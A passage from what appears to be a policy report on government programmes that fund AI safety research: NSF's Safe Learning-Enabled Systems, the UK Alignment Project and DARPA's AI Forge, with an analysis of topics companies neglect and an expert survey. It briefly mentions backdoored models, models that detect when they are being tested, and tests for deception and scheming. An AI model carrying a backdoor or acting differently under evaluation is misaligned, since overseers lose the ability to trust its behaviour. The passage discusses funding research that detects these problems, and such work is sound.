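In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or the learning methods that control such machines:

- Princeton University is developing a supervisor that watches what a robot does and intervenes when necessary.
- The University of Virginia is stress-testing driving software in rare but realistic situations, then changing the software so that it doesn't fail in the same way again.
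- The universities of Illinois and South Carolina are extending Simplex, an older design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. The pump controller in the earlier water tank example works in a similar way.

Only two of the 11 projects were mainly about generative AI. A Harvard team is looking for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and Illinois is studying how to enforce safety limits on what such systems generate. This balance is understandable, since ChatGPT was three months old when NSF issued the call, but the programme therefore did little directly for the kind of AI that now causes most concern.

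Most of the programme's researchers came from control theory (the mathematics of steering machines), formal methods, or the study of machines run by software, according to *Science of Safe AI*. Myers's results would lead us to expect this, since these fields already had methods for proving machines safe. The work may be more than relabelled older research, because neural networks create problems that older control methods can't handle. But the programme seems to have brought few specialists in language models into safety research.

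The workshop, held at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, was partly an attempt to correct this. Its organizers invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing to meet the grant recipients. The participants could not settle on one definition of safety. They noted that it might mean avoiding collisions for an aircraft and avoiding made-up answers for a chatbot. They agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on its context, so a robot spilling water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

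They also counted resistance to attackers as a main type of safety, although NSF's call had excluded it. They criticized much existing research on such attacks as too artificial. Vision researchers, for example, often study tiny mathematical changes to an image, when the practical problem is more likely to be rain, fog or a deliberately altered object.

#### How it ended

The last deadline for proposals to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme was in January 2024, and its page is now marked "Archived". Some of the research continues under a second-round award that lasts until September 2027, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for researchers who study machines run by software.

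Two rounds are probably too few to create a lasting field. If the recipients behave like the British researchers Madsen and Nielsen studied, many will return to their earlier interests as their grants end. NSF could still learn a lot from the programme by comparing the winners with the rejected applicants, who have had two to three years to show whether they would do the work without a grant.

### The Alignment Project

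The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund alignment research. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000, well below Myers's estimate of what it costs to get researchers to change topic substantially.

Besides money, the institute can give recipients cloud computing credits, and its alignment researchers can help them plan their projects and discuss ideas. This should make changing topics easier for, say, a cognitive scientist who knows how people make decisions but has never worked on a language model. Coburn recommends something similar.

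The project can also connect researchers with private investors who want to fund commercial alignment products, but this form of help is more likely to create spillover. A business could spread a good safety method much faster than an academic paper would. But investors will prefer methods that customers want to buy, as RLHF turned out to be, and companies have the most reason to develop those anyway.

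#### Money from AI companies

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's total. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also supported the project, alongside charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's contribution equals about an hour and a quarter of its spending on computing, based on $50 billion of such spending in 2026 and an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

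Company money pays for more projects, and a company may be more likely to try a method it helped to fund. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, says that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. Outside researchers can test an assumption that everyone inside a company shares, which is hard for the company to achieve by hiring more staff.

But a company might otherwise have given the same money to outside safety researchers through its own grants, in which case its donation adds no new money to the field. Companies might also prefer topics that improve their products, or avoid findings that would embarrass them. The project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, academics such as Yoshua Bengio, and the head of the non-profit Redwood Research. Company expertise is useful on such a board, but the institute should make the final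 choice of projects and let researchers publish unwelcome results without a donor's permission.

#### The second round

In February 2026, the UK government said a second round would open that summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says on the project's website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

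This may be only a change of format, but the uncertainty makes it more expensive to bring new researchers into the field. An established alignment researcher can look for money elsewhere, but a mathematician who has spent two years learning the subject and then finds no second grant has good reason to go back to mathematics.

### AI Forge

AI Forge, the newest American programme, combines safety with other aims. It is a joint effort by DARPA and NSF, working with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities will lead short, fast projects and use computing power and models at a scale that few of them could afford. A non-profit organization will run the forum in which universities, companies and agencies choose and manage the projects.

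DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control here means making AI systems do what people intend, and limiting or correcting them when they don't. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies discussed the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, which should help it avoid funding research on problems companies have already solved.

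DARPA justifies the programme with the undersupply argument, saying that companies underfund these challenges because they lack immediate commercial payoff. It also wants to make the research less risky so that companies will invest in it later. If that works, further grants on the same topics will add less and less, and DARPA should fund other topics.

Solving several of the challenges would fill gaps described in earlier sections. One is to develop tests that detect a backdoor's effects even if nobody can find the training data that caused it. Another is to develop evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A third is to develop a method that needs no access to an AI system's internal workings to trace the causes of failures that appear only after the system has taken many steps. An outside auditor could use such a method on almost any company's model.

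Other challenges would probably advance capabilities as well. One is how to evaluate AI systems for science when they know more than any human expert. People need such evaluations to trust the results, but DARPA also wants the challenge to advance systems that plan and carry out complex research by computer. Developers could also use reliable scores for scientific work to train models, as they use proof checkers in mathematics.

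Models that keep learning after deployment need protection because an enemy could gradually corrupt what they learn. DARPA holds that the military benefits of such models outweigh the risks. A good defence would make each model safer, but it would also lead agencies to use more of them.

#### What the agencies expect from it

The agencies are open about these other aims. Erwin Gianchandani, a senior official at NSF, says AI Forge "will propel advancements in AI capabilities" for the benefit of national security. DARPA says the research could speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. It tells AI companies that taking part will improve their credibility in national security and let them draw on the best university researchers.

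An agency that adopts an existing model doesn't make it more capable, although its payments may help fund the next one. But adoption alone can cancel a safety gain. An AI system that fails in 2% of 1,000 missions fails 20 times. If research halves the failure rate and the agency then uses the system in 3,000 missions, it fails 30 times. The extra missions may be worth it, especially if people would have made more mistakes than the system, but agencies should count total failures as well as the failure rate.

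It is too early to say which challenges will receive the most money. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked which universities were interested, but these described what researchers could do and were not full proposals. The forum could apply NSF's rule on downstream effects to each project. For a project on AI scientists, for example, it could pay for methods of catching false results and leave companies to pay for making AI scientists more productive.

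### Topics that companies leave undone

All three programmes depend on someone's judgement of what companies will neglect. To try to identify these gaps, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers by topic in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% covered better ways of using human feedback, 24% interpretability, 13% robustness and 11% safety evaluations. No other topic accounted for more than 4%.

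Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies stood to gain from each topic. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does all three fairly well. Delaney and colleagues expected three topics to remain neglected:

- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them;
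- multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when AI systems interact;
- safety by design, which means building systems that are safe from the start, for instance with mathematical proofs.

The first prediction soon looked doubtful, because Anthropic's 2025 auditing game and *AuditBench* both used such models. Safety by design has received some public money, including from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Funders should therefore expect any list of neglected topics to be out of date within a year or two, and check what companies are doing before each new call for proposals.

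Multi-agent safety still looks like a good candidate for public funding. The 2024 review found no company papers on it. If agents from two companies cause an accident together, each company can blame the other, so neither has a strong reason to pay for prevention. One of DARPA's 15 challenges covers part of the problem, namely how a group of agents can keep working safely after an attacker takes over one of them.

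#### The experts' priorities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate up to 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part. For each area they knew, they rated two statements from 1 to 5: that solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. An area's score for how promising it is equals the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

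| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Progress from $10 million (number of ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge and change with scale | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
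| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The exact order means little, because the top area would have dropped to third place if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5. O'Brien and colleagues say the results show only a general direction. The respondents also rated the fields they knew best, and many were included because they had written important papers in those fields. Researchers may sincerely overrate the subject they chose for their careers.

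The broader pattern is more convincing. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and research on interactions between agents also ranked highly. Eight areas scored highly for importance but not for what $10 million could achieve. Some involved security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI systems, and others required a deep understanding of how models work. These eight areas may suit a government better than a small charity, because governments can pay for large projects over many years.

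The survey did not ask about spillover, which matters for areas like the top-ranked one. Knowing how abilities change with scale helps a government prepare for dangerous abilities, but it also helps a company decide what to train next. Monitoring AI agents is a safer choice on the available evidence, because it had nine ratings for both questions, more than any other area in the table, and a monitor is more useful for catching bad behaviour than for building a stronger model.

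If a good safeguard already exists and companies don't use it, a standard or a condition in a government contract would probably do more than another research grant.

### The size of the earmarks

Public earmarks are small compared with private giving. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and the first round of the Alignment Project total about $55 million, spread over several years and partly paid by private donors. Coefficient Giving expects to give $1 billion in 2026 alone, about 18 times as much.

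If a project is attractive to a private donor, a public grant may only save the donor money, although the donor might then spend it on another safety project. Public money probably adds more where private donors are at a disadvantage. A government can test models with classified information about weapons and support university posts for decades. It can also reach researchers in fields such as control theory who have never dealt with an AI safety charity.

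A new $100 million programme would be nearly twice as large as those two combined. It could pay for ten of the $10 million investments in the expert survey, or for about 170 projects of the Alignment Project's average size, nearly three times as many as the first round supported. Unless many strong applicants went unfunded in that round, the agency would have to accept weaker proposals or recruit people from other fields. The cost per researcher could then be closer to Myers's $4 million than to the project's £450,000.
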